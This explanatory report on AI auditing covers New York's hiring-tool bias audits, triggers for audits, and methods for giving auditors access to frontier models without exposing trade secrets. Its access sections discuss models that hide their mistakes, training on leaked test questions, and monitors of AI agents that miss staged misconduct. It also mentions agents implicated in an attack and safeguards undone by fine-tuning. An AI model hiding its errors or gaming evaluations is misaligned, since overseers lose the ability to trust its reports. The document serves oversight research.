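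Missing information was a larger problem. In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed people whose sex or race the auditor didn't know. Gerchick and colleagues estimated the possible effect by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and there are *x* unknown applicants, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). In the earlier example, if 50 more applicants had not stated their sex, the women's selection rate could be as low as 30/200, or 15%, or as high as 80/200, or 40%. The men's rate was 30%, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.33, compared with the reported 0.67. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they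 assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

### How the city enforced the law

The city gave the law to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head told the council that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the previous administration had provided no new resources to fill the gap. She added that the agency had not received many complaints.

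The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, suggested one reason in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and the helpline misrouted 75% of them, so they never reached the agency. The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned matters such as audit quality and auditor independence, and the agency has not confirmed them.

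The Comptroller called the enforcement system ineffective. It found that the law allows the agency to investigate on its own initiative, which Wright and colleagues had understood it not to, and that the agency rarely tried. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits, so it gains if employers expect stricter enforcement.

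WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reported that the agency's new commissioner, Sam Levine, announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists in September 2026, and that the agency has warned companies about harmful uses of algorithms. The division would address the lack of expertise, but it can't widen the definition.

Other states have not copied the audit requirement. Illinois requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in employment decisions, and Connecticut will require similar notices from October 2027, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). It's unclear whether New York's record deterred them. New York is still collecting evidence. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect employees.

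New York's experience would lower two of the hiring tool's scores in the example. The ratio was harder to check than it seemed, because auditors interpreted its definition in different ways. Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, 54% contained a ratio above 1, which should be impossible if the highest group's rate is always the divisor. If the score for standards falls from 4 to 3 and the score for access from 4 to 2, the hiring tool's total with feasibility counted three times drops from 44 to 35, well behind the medical device. The medical device's scores might also drop in a real trial. A task force should therefore check its access and standards scores with a few phone calls to vendors and auditors before it ranks anything.

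### A product, a model or a company

Audits under New York's Local Law 144 examine a product in one use. The case for auditing this way is that harm depends on how a product is used. Employers set different cut-off scores for the same hiring software, so it may treat groups equally at one company but not at another. Fields such as employment and medicine also have laws and professional norms to audit against. But employers in New York could pool their data for an audit, and readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report. An audit of pooled data covers the product in general and provides little information about any one use.

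An audit could also examine the underlying model. A single frontier model may power thousands of products, so fixing one fault in the model can improve all of them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model. But behaviour also depends on the software around the model, such as the tools it can use and the filters on its answers. Developers change this software constantly, so a model audit may be out of date in some respects within days or weeks.

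*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends auditing the whole organisation, on the grounds that risk comes from the combination of digital systems, computing hardware and the way a company makes decisions. Suppose a laboratory never releases its strongest model but lets it write code and run experiments internally. A product audit would miss the model because it isn't part of a product. A model audit might show that the model can break into computers, but it wouldn't show who can give the model a password or whether managers overrode the safety team's objections. An auditor would have to examine the company to find that out, and to judge how well it protects its models from theft.

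Organisational audits are also the least developed kind. When the paper appeared in January 2026, outside assessors mostly tested models and seldom saw how companies used them internally. The paper's authors knew of no explicit third-party assessment of a frontier company's safety culture. The paper's scale of AI Assurance Levels places a more holistic review of company-level risks one level above the best current practice.

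The claim being audited should determine what the auditor examines. To check "our tool doesn't disadvantage women applying for jobs here", the auditor needs to examine a product in use. "Our model refuses to help with biological weapons" is mostly about a model and its safeguards, while "we follow our safety framework" is about a company. Problems arise when an auditor examines less than the claim covers, for example by testing a released model and then vouching for the developer's safety practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an abstraction error.

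### What should trigger an audit

A voluntary task force can pick its first audits by name, but a law or an industry standard needs a rule for deciding who must be audited. *Frontier AI Auditing* concludes in an appendix that any such rule will sometimes be wrong, either burdening a company that poses little risk or letting a dangerous system escape scrutiny.

Computing power was an early favourite as a criterion for selecting frontier models, because regulators can express it as a number and developers can estimate before training whether they will cross the threshold. But early rules counted the computing power used in pre-training, when a language model learns from a huge body of text. Developers now get more of their improvements from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from feedback, and from letting the finished model compute for longer before it answers.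 Two systems with identical pre-training could therefore have very different abilities and still fall on the same side of the threshold.

Revenue and spending are also easy to measure, and companies can predict whether a rule will cover them. Illinois, for example, uses a revenue threshold. But revenue reflects sales, so a laboratory that keeps its best model for internal research could fall below the threshold. A spending threshold would probably cover that laboratory but might miss a small company that cheaply adapts someone else's powerful model. Either threshold can also cover a large company whose AI is harmless.

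Measured capability is the most relevant basis for choosing which systems to audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. How many systems this covers depends on the speed of progress. If the best score was 90 a year ago and is 92 today, only systems within two points of the leader qualify. If today's best score is 140, systems up to 50 points behind qualify. Broad tests also miss specialised systems, such as a model trained on biological data that does badly at everything except one dangerous task. The paper suggests adding separate thresholds for particular risks and requiring an audit of any system that crosses one.

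New York used field of use to decide which systems needed an audit. The European Union's AI Act also lists high-risk uses, including some in employment. This approach directs auditors to fields where AI affects people and where rules often exist already. It fails when companies can avoid an audit by describing their systems as outside the field, as New York employers could. It also misses harm in uses that nobody thought to list. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that prominent audits concentrate on consequential settings such as hiring and child protection, although stereotyping also happens in mundane interactions. The paper looks for bias in a sample of everyday activities. General-purpose models make the problem of unlisted uses worse because their developers can't list every use in advance.

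Combining triggers reduces the misses but brings in more companies that pose little risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions. It also warns that a low threshold could create more demand than good auditors can meet, which would encourage others to do poor audits quickly. Small start-ups, it adds, might drop a product if they couldn't handle even a basic audit. Whichever trigger a task force recommends, New York's experience suggests that a company that considers itself exempt should have to file a short statement explaining why. Outsiders could then tell an exempt company from one that ignores the law.

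### Present harms or the most capable models

These choices all involve a dispute over whether auditing should start with systems that already affect many people or with the most capable models. One argument for starting with existing systems is fairness, because job applicants and patients face the errors now and rarely choose the software. The better argument is that a new profession should first practise where it can discover its mistakes. If an auditor says that a scan reader misses few tumours, patients' later diagnoses will eventually show whether that was right. But an auditor who wrongly says that a laboratory's agents are unlikely to cause a catastrophe may not discover the error until it is too late. New York's auditors disagreed about how to calculate a ratio of two percentages, which suggests that the profession may not be ready to audit large groups of agents.

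Supporters of starting with frontier models reply that waiting for such feedback means waiting for a disaster. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that oversight in many industries began only after major accidents, and argues that people understand the newest systems least. New York's timetable also supports starting early. A council member sponsored the bill in early 2020, enforcement began in 2023, and at the end of 2025 the Comptroller still found enforcement ineffective. If audits of frontier laboratories take as long to get right, they will have to begin well before they are reliable.

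The choice depends heavily on how many lessons from one kind of audit apply to the other. New York's experience with hiring audits has shown that any audit law needs a definition that companies can't easily escape, a public place for the reports and an agency able to understand them. But skill at calculating impact ratios does little to help auditors investigate agents, so another round of hiring audits wouldn't prepare anyone for that work. This favours starting with the frontier laboratories if the aim is to learn something new, but it is a weaker argument for neglecting everyone else, because the two kinds of audit mostly need different people and would compete more for money and political attention than for staff.

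The signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire auditors, so auditing will begin at the frontier laboratories whatever a task force prefers. A task force with two pilots could use one to have those auditors check a single narrow claim about internal agents at two companies. If the task force's real scores resembled the invented ones, the other pilot should go to a medical device.

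## Giving auditors access without giving away trade secrets

The auditors whom the White House accord's signatories hire by the end of December will need to see information those companies keep secret. Brundage and colleagues' second question in 2020 was how to arrange this without giving away intellectual property. Companies have sometimes argued that auditors hardly need to look inside. In 2021, when the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google told it that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call that claim unsubstantiated in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Whether Google was right depends on what the auditor is trying to find out.

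### What a developer has to protect, and from whom

The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* says that an attack on an AI system could steal its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), expose sensitive data or change how the system behaves. An audit adds people who could leak secrets and computers that attackers could break into.

| Secret | Harm if it gets out | Whom the developer has to fear |
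|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Whoever copies them has the model, and can often undo its safeguards with a little extra training | Criminals, foreign governments, rivals |
| Training methods and model design | A rival saves months of experiments | Rivals, including those who later hire the auditor's staff |
| Training data | Rivals copy it, or its owners sue | Rivals, copyright holders |
| Information about users | People lose their privacy | Criminals, careless auditors |
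| Release dates and other plans | Rivals or investors act on the news early | Rivals, traders |
| Hazardous findings, such as a way round a safeguard | Somebody uses the finding before the developer fixes the fault | Anyone who wants to misuse the model |

Auditors have secrets too, above all their test questions. A developer that sees the questions can train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident.

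METR found in 2026 that an auditor working for several developers is an attractive target for thieves. It sorts its data into four categories, from least to most sensitive: material it has already published; unpublished work on public models; the outputs of private models and the keys that give access to those models; and developers' training methods, release dates and internal incidents.

In August, METR (2026) described two security incidents. In one of them, a researcher who had no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server in March. The server required a login, but a fault in the software, which an AI had largely written, silently disabled it. An attacker found the server, stole a key for using public models and used it for three weeks, running up about $600,000 worth of usage. The models' developer had given METR free access, so no bill or spending limit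 raised an alarm, and METR's evaluations use so much computing that the extra traffic did not stand out.

In early May, attackers possibly seeking access to frontier models began probing METR's public systems and trying to trick its staff into giving up passwords. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database query tool with a bug that could have let outsiders read unpublished results. The database was supposed to hold only data on public models, but it also contained some outputs from private ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had tried the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug.

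METR and its security consultants believe that no attacker reached sensitive information in either case. This is METR's own account, which it reworded slightly after some of the companies it works with had read a draft. The March attack did limited damage because METR keeps most researchers away from sensitive data. By May, an ordinary filing mistake had partly broken that separation. METR has since hired a security lead and moved its public services onto separate systems. It can afford this because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. Smaller auditors would struggle to match this, so a task force that wants many auditors has to decide how much security each must have.

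### What each kind of access can establish

If a developer says, "We did not train this model to hide its mistakes from users," the auditor has to find out whether the model hides its mistakes and whether its training caused it to.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. The auditor could give it difficult tasks until it has made 1,000 mistakes, and count how many it admits when asked to check its work. If it admits all of them, the auditor can be about 95% confident that it hides fewer than 0.3% of its mistakes on tasks of that kind, because a model that hid 0.3% would admit all 1,000 only about one time in 20 (0.997<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.05). But Casper and colleagues point out that an AI system can receive so many different inputs that testers must guess which ones matter, and they miss failures that only unusual inputs set off.

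Casper and colleagues give several more reasons to distrust such tests. A developer that knows the questions can train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor also can't tell whether a behavior comes from the model or from the filters around it, so a filter that adds "I may be wrong" to every answer would make the model look honest. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve this, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

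White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and its internal activity as it runs. The auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output and use the results to find inputs that make the model fail, which is much faster than guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether a behaviour the developer suppressed comes back.

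A third white-box method tests for information that a model holds but leaves out of its answers. The auditor records the model's internal activity during thousands of right and wrong answers, then trains a simple program to distinguish them using only that activity. If the program can identify wrong answers that the model presented as certain, the model probably holds information about its mistakes that its answers leave out. If the program can't, that is some evidence that the model lacks this information, although a better program might find it. Casper and colleagues apply the same reasoning to flattery. If nobody can tell from a model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. They add that these methods are imperfect and still developing.

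None of this shows whether the developer trained the model to hide mistakes, because the weights don't record the reasons for their values. To find out, the auditor needs "outside-the-box" access, Casper and colleagues' term for access to documents, logs and staff. The auditor could read the code that scored the model's answers during training, sample the training data, ask engineers whether they had noticed the problem, and use checkpoints to see when the behaviour began.

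These records might show that human raters gave higher scores to confident answers, which taught the model to conceal its doubts even though nobody planned this. The developer's claim would then be true if "train" means "train on purpose" but false if it means "reward during training". The auditor should make the developer choose one meaning before the work starts. Where the records are incomplete, the auditor has to rely on a company attestation, a formal statement by the developer that the auditor may cite but often can't check.

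*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every audit needs at least black-box testing. Documents describe what a developer meant to build, but outputs are concrete evidence about the system that people use. Black-box tests also work regardless of what is inside the system, and they put fewer secrets at risk. The paper doesn't settle when auditors need more access. Casper and colleagues also consider black-box queries useful, so the two papers partly agree. Black-box tests are a useful first step in finding out whether a model hides its mistakes, but they can't show what the developer rewarded.

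METR's pilot with four developers in early 2026 offers newer evidence on what deeper access adds. METR wanted to know whether people could monitor the most capable models by reading the reasoning the models write out before they answer. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its evidence included tests of how well models performed without written reasoning, information about the models' design, and statements from the companies that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Outsiders could run the performance tests on any public model, but they couldn't have obtained the design information or the company statements by sending prompts. METR writes that this access let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR wrote the report for its donors, who would welcome that claim, but the evidence it lists supports it.

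The statements about legible reasoning are company attestations, so auditors still take a lot on trust, even on a subject so closely related to hidden mistakes. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels that reflect this reliance on trust. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out any deception that mattered to their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues write that the top two levels are not yet feasible, so no auditor can currently give that kind of assurance about how a developer trained its model.

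### Contracts and separated teams

The oldest protection is a contract in which the auditor and the developer agree which information is confidential, who may see it and what happens after a breach. Casper and colleagues recommend copying financial auditing, where firms train their staff in confidentiality and, in the United States, an oversight board sets common standards for registered auditors.

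The auditor then has to keep secrets from most of its own staff. In the system METR (2026) described in February, each private model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff avoid naming its developer even when everyone in the conversation knows who it is. Only the researchers on an evaluation can see the model's outputs, and they work in their own private copy of METR's code. METR labels documents and chat channels with one of six confidentiality levels. It also puts new employees through mock questioning to practise deflecting a curious friend or journalist.

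METR's list of likely slips shows how easily secrets get out. A calendar entry may appear on a screen outside a meeting room. An employee who says that METR does *not* have access to a certain model helps listeners work out which models it can access. Even a bet on a public prediction market could reveal confidential information.

These measures take staff time and leave fewer colleagues able to check a piece of work. Their main weakness is that penalties under a contract can't undo a leak. They are still enough for many audits of documents. For example, in early 2026 Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would commit sabotage. METR (2026) published a review that also covered what Anthropic had removed from the public version.

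### Work on the company's premises

A developer can keep files from leaving its building by having auditors work on site, where they use company machines and take away only notes that the company has checked. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

Several AI investigations have already worked this way. METR's investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, according to their report, which beSpacific (2026) republished. METR also placed a researcher inside Anthropic for three weeks to test the company's monitoring of its own agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Embedded evaluators, such as Accenture's staff at Anthropic and those in OpenAI's November agreements, make this kind of access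 ongoing.

On-site audits take up a lot of scarce specialists' time. Sending three people for three weeks to each of the accord's six signatories would take 54 person-weeks, more than a year of one person's work, and each company would need its own engineers to help them. The company also controls the machines, so it could see which files the auditors open and which tests they run. That matters little when they are reading training records, but it would compromise any test the company isn't supposed to see.

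### Interfaces that return results but not weights

Auditors can do some white-box work remotely by writing programs that the developer runs on the real model, returning only the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if the auditor can run any analysis but can't copy the weights. OpenAI offered an early, narrow version when it let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without giving them the model. A developer can also supply a mock model with invented weights so that auditors can debug their programs before running them on the real one.

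It is hard to decide which results are safe to return. Suppose one layer of a model turns a list of 4,000 numbers into another list by multiplying it by a grid of weights. An auditor who can read both lists for 4,000 sufficiently varied prompts has enough equations to calculate every weight in the grid. Seeing a few of the weights directly would reveal very little. Because these judgements are technical and a developer could use them as an excuse to refuse access, Casper and colleagues suggest letting the developer object to a specific request and having somebody else decide. A task force could write that procedure into its access protocol. Building the interface is harder, and Casper and colleagues called it an open research problem in 2024.

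An ordinary interface also exposes the auditor's questions to the developer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. Google has long promised outside testers by contract that it will not log their prompts. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, accept that questions could still leak by accident.

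### Secure hardware

Some chips can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. Engineers also call this a trusted execution environment. An enclave can hide the auditor's questions from the developer and the developer's weights from the auditor. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe:

1. One party rents a machine with an enclave. This party can switch the machine off but gains no other privilege.
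2. The chip computes a fingerprint of all the software it is running and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. Both parties check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the software they agreed on. This check is hardware attestation.
4. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted questions. Each side approves the code that the other wants to run.
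5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

The code can contain trade secrets too, so each side may black out parts of it. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as adding two tables of numbers. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave.

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, first tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a rehearsal with no secret material, in which the participants ran GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of public biology data. The process took 28 minutes. Moving the files and computing took just over one minute, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though everyone was on the same call.

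Enclaves used to be far too slow for large models. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) ran Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, compressed to fit in an enclave on ordinary processors. At its speed of 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours, compared with eight minutes on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. GPUs with their own secure mode have removed most of this slowdown. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured the loss of speed on Nvidia's H100, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured it on the newer B200 with much larger models.

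| Test | Model | Chips | Cost of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | 8 billion weights, compressed | Ordinary processors | 2.2 times the price without an enclave, and about 48 times the price on a GPU |
| Chrapek and Copik | Language models | H100 GPU | 4–8% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | 229 billion weights | Four B200 GPUs | About 1.5% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | 229 billion weights | Eight B200 GPUs | About 3% less output |
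| Asad and Grunseid | Training of models with about 40 billion weights | Eight B200 GPUs | 10–13% slower |

Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in reporting small speed losses, but they compared runs on the same machine with the secure mode on and off. They also report speed losses of 30–40% with badly configured software. They measured only speed and did not test whether the protection would withstand an attack.

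The first test with real secrets on both sides came in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that outsiders tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models, in an enclave on a single H100. AVERI used unreleased prompts about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute then used its own prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

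The pilot fell short of the full procedure in several ways. Flash Lite depends on some of Google's private code, which would have taken too much work to rewrite, so AVERI accepted code that nobody outside Google could fully inspect. Outsiders could not rebuild every piece of the enclave's software to confirm its fingerprint. Google's services signed and verified the attestation, so the evaluators were partly trusting the company they were testing. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that even a perfect attestation proves only which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct.

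Google also owned the building. In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which someone with physical access to a machine extracts secrets by fitting a small device between the processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reported that keys stolen with TEE.fail can also defeat the secure mode of Nvidia's GPUs. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates the company's position that its chips aren't meant to withstand such physical attacks. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says that a real fix requires hardware changes, and that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack because intruders can't reach them.

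A data centre's guards keep out strangers, but they work for its owner. When the developer is also the cloud company, the auditor has to trust it not to tamper with its own machines. Nothing suggests that Google tampered with them, and doing so would have put its cloud business at risk for a few test prompts. A task force could still remove the doubt cheaply by requiring a host that neither side controls. The 2024 trial, for example, ran on the cloud of Microsoft, which was not a party to the test.

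Trask and colleagues say that the main obstacle is now the human effort of legal agreements and code review, not computing. Model size is another obstacle, because the largest models need many machines working together and the pilot used one GPU. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards. An enclave can help an auditor find out whether a model hides its mistakes, but it can't replace interviews with the engineers who trained the model.

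### Fingerprints of logs

A developer can make its records harder to falsify by committing to their contents before an auditor asks for them. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters that acts as its fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. Each night during training, the developer would compute a fingerprint of that day's log together with the previous night's fingerprint, and send it to the auditor. A year later, the auditor could ask for the log of 3 March and compute the fingerprint again. If someone had rewritten the log since then, the new fingerprint would not match the one the developer sent.

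This costs almost nothing, and the auditor learns nothing from the fingerprints alone. The developer should add a random number to any short record before fingerprinting it. Otherwise, a rival could discover a release date by computing the fingerprints of all 365 possible days. The developer can also prove that an entry belongs to a log without handing over the whole log. If it arranges a million entries in a tree in which each fingerprint covers the two below it, about 20 fingerprints are enough, because 2<sup>20</sup> is roughly a million.

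A commitment shows that nobody has changed the log since that night, but the log may already have been false or incomplete. An auditor can look for missing training runs by comparing the log with records of how much computing the company used.

Fingerprints can also tie an audit to a particular model. In Schnabl and colleagues' system, the enclave publishes the fingerprints of the model and the test along with the score. A customer who later uses the model in another enclave can check that it is the one the auditor tested. Any update to the model changes its fingerprint, so a developer that updates its model every week would need either a new test every week or a rule about which changes require one.

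### Computing on hidden numbers

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data, and without a special chip. Suppose three developers want to publish the total number of serious incidents involving their agents, but none will reveal its own count. The first had 12 incidents. It splits 12 into three random-looking numbers that add up to 12, such as 40, −35 and 7. It keeps one and sends one to each of the other developers, who do the same with their own counts. Each developer then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total, and no developer has seen another's count.

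With only two companies, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. The method therefore protects the inputs, but the result can still reveal information. It works well for sums, but running a large language model this way is much harder because the model performs billions of multiplications for every word, and each round of multiplying requires the parties to exchange messages. Trask and colleagues use enclaves to get a similar effect far more efficiently, but both sides then have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

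A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could publish a fingerprint of its model and attach to each answer a proof that this exact model produced it. The auditor would not need the weights or a trusted chip. Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs for machine learning as "orders of magnitude slower" than their own approach. Even if that means only 100 times slower, a test that takes one day with their approach would take more than three months with these proofs. For the near future, a task force could use them for small calculations but should not plan a frontier audit around them.

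### METR's pilot with four companies

The deepest multi-company assessment so far is a pilot that METR, an outside organisation, ran in early 2026. Four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each let METR examine their most capable internal models. The pilot relied mainly on agreements about who could see and publish what.

METR first negotiated contracts with help from the law firm Neal & Leroy. Any company could leave without public notice until it approved the release of its non-public information. The assessment covered the period from 16 February to 16 March. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its best internal model or models, including the raw reasoning that they write before answering, which developers often hide from customers. METR also received non-public information about what the models could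 do, how the company used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was progressing.

METR combined this with its own tests, public documents, and findings from its researcher's three weeks inside Anthropic, a project that an Anthropic employee had started separately. It then wrote a private report for each company. Each company reviewed the non-public information about itself, decided what METR could disclose, and could have details removed or made anonymous.

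Finally, METR wrote a public report of more than 300 pages. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. The companies had no right to approve the text, whereas under some earlier arrangements METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

The public report opens with a redaction statement in which METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the four companies removed nothing that was "important to our conclusions". METR used almost the same wording for its investigation at OpenAI in the summer. Readers of confidential audits often can't tell whether a company removed a trade secret or an embarrassing fact. With this statement, they still can't see what is missing, but an outsider who has seen it vouches that it would not have changed the conclusions.

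The statement's value depends on METR's judgement. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant, a standard it admits is subjective. Companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main points, but none of these redactions met that standard. METR acknowledges that it was slow to challenge redactions because it needs good relations with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR says it stands by its conclusions, but the pilot was not designed to hold companies firmly to account.

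A task force could strengthen the statement without exposing secrets. The auditor could publish how many passages each company removed and on what topics, for example "nine on model design, three on staff and two on incidents". A second auditor could read the unredacted text and say whether it agrees. The silent exit is harder to fix. If a company leaves after a bad private report, the public sees only the companies that stayed, and the group looks safer than it is. METR offered the exit to get companies to join, and a later round could ask them to give it up once testing starts.

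### Secrets that technology cannot protect

Four leading developers opened their best internal models to an outsider, and Google tested one of its models without seeing the questions, so it is hard to argue that secrecy makes deep audits impractical. But the companies in METR's pilot chose to take part, could leave, and dealt with one organisation they already knew. A law that sent in many auditors would still create more places where secrets could leak. If each of five auditors had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one would be nearly 10%. METR's experience in March and May suggests that the risk is real even for a careful auditor.

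Technical safeguards, such as keeping model weights in an enclave, protect files much better than ideas because they can't erase what an auditor remembers. An auditor who learns that a promising training method failed could save a rival months of work with one remark, perhaps without noticing. Casper and colleagues reply that developers already face this risk when they hire researchers from each other, as they regularly do, and that those researchers know far more than an auditor does. That is a good answer for any single company, but an employee usually carries away the secrets of one developer, while an auditor may see those of several developers within a few months.

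Published findings can also reveal secrets. METR concluded that none of the four companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. Readers needed to know this to judge the risk, but it also gave competitors information about the design of those models. Other findings are hazardous to publish. An auditor who discovers a way round a safeguard should tell the developer urgently and keep it from everyone else. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, recently changed how it secures its evaluations and said in October that work remained.

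Secrets in people's heads can be protected mostly through rules about people. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues recommend showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies in either direction. For records too sensitive for any outsider to read, they suggest letting an AI write a summary, although the auditor would have to trust it.

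For the claim about hidden mistakes, a developer could run the auditor's secret questions in an enclave on a third party's machines and let two people read its training records at its offices. Those two people would learn how the developer rewards its models. Most of what they learned about a particular model would be out of date by the end of a one-year cooling-off period, because developers replace models within months, but knowledge of a good training method could stay valuable for much longer.

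## What auditors may publish and whom they may talk to

An auditor who has read a developer's training records at its offices cannot freely publish their contents. The company reviews the auditor's report before publication, and it has often decided in advance which employees the auditor may question. Both arrangements depend on the contract. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations to work inside the company, and the terms leave OpenAI with considerable control over its own assessment.

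### From a finding to a public report

Suppose an auditor tests a monitor, a program that watches a developer's AI agents for misconduct. The auditor stages 80 cases of misconduct, and the monitor misses 12 of them. That result would typically reach the public in five steps:

1. The auditor writes a private draft with the full evidence and sends it to the company.
2. The company points out factual errors, starts fixing the monitor and marks the passages it considers confidential.
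3. The auditor accepts each redaction or suggests wording that makes the same point without the secret.
4. If they can't agree, they take the dispute to senior managers or to a committee outside management.
5. The auditor publishes the report and says what is missing.

OpenAI's own principles for this process, published in September, would give companies time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense if criminals could exploit the problem, but without a deadline, a company could also use it to withhold a finding that is merely embarrassing.

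Company review can change a report without removing any facts. METR says it edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), its report on the Hugging Face attack, after feedback from OpenAI. In a footnote, METR adds that its staff knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't see what the report would have been like without these pressures. An auditor could give its first draft to whoever hears disputes, who could then compare it with the published version.

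METR has found a good way to handle companies that revise their documents in response to a review. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, it published both its original review and an updated one that covered Anthropic's planned changes. An appendix lists the differences, so readers can see which criticisms Anthropic answered. METR had done the same in March with its review of Anthropic's sabotage report.

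### Redactions that protect secrets and redactions that hide results

Suppose an auditor writes in a draft report, "The monitor, which the company trained by method X, missed 12 of 80 cases." The company could black out "method X" to protect a secret, and readers would still learn how well the monitor works. Blacking out "12 of 80" would hide an unfavourable result that would be of little use to a rival. Many passages are harder to classify. A full description of one missed case might reveal both the training method and a serious failure, so the company would have both a good and a bad reason to redact it.

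An auditor can help readers judge the company's motives for withholding material, most simply by labeling each gap with its subject and the reason for it. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased others in curly brackets, so readers still got the substance. OpenAI also removed part of one agent's name for the same reason. It's unclear what secret the name could reveal, but the omission doesn't affect the findings.

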